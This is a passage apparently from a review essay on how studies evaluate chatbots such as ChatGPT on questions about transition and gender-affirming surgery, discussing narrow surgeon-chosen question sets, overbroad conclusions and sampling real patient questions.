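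The general public also asks hostile questions. *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter* tested two models on real questions about trans identity from Quora, a public question-and-answer site. The models gave supportive replies even to highly transphobic prompts, though the researchers also found some highly transphobic replies. The researchers judged the replies using their own knowledge of the trans community, and a critic of affirming care might find some of the supportive ones one-sided.

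### The case for a narrow set

Surgeons have good reasons to ask about drains and scars. Wound care, activity, drainage and swelling accounted for 230 (52%) of the 444 postoperative messages that Lava and colleagues counted. Bad advice on any of these can harm a patient within days. Surgeons also know the answers, so a small panel can grade replies without first settling what the evidence on transition shows. A clinic that wants to know whether to warn its patients about ChatGPT can manage a study of ten questions on one operation.

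Some studies drew conclusions broader than the questions they tested. Tekin and colleagues concluded from 20 questions that ChatGPT 3.5 can give accurate information about "the path and treatment process" of transition. Hirpara and colleagues generalized from one operation to complex medical information. A surgeon's experience of what patients ask also leaves out people at earlier stages, because her patients have already found a clinic and usually know what they want. Someone who is still unsure, under 18 or too embarrassed to ask a doctor has more reason to try a chatbot first.

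Difficulty in grading doesn't explain all of these omissions. A panel could grade questions about fertility, stopping testosterone before surgery, or the law in a particular state much as it grades questions about surgical drains. The question about regret does need a careful marking key, and "Should I transition?" can't have a single correct answer.

A team could also draw questions at random, with permission, from clinic calls and forum posts instead of choosing them itself. Latt and colleagues showed with their callers in Melbourne that real questions can work as a test set. The sample would have to be fairly large. If 5% of patients' questions were about fertility, a random set of ten would have only a 40% chance of including one, while a set of 100 would have a more than 99% chance.
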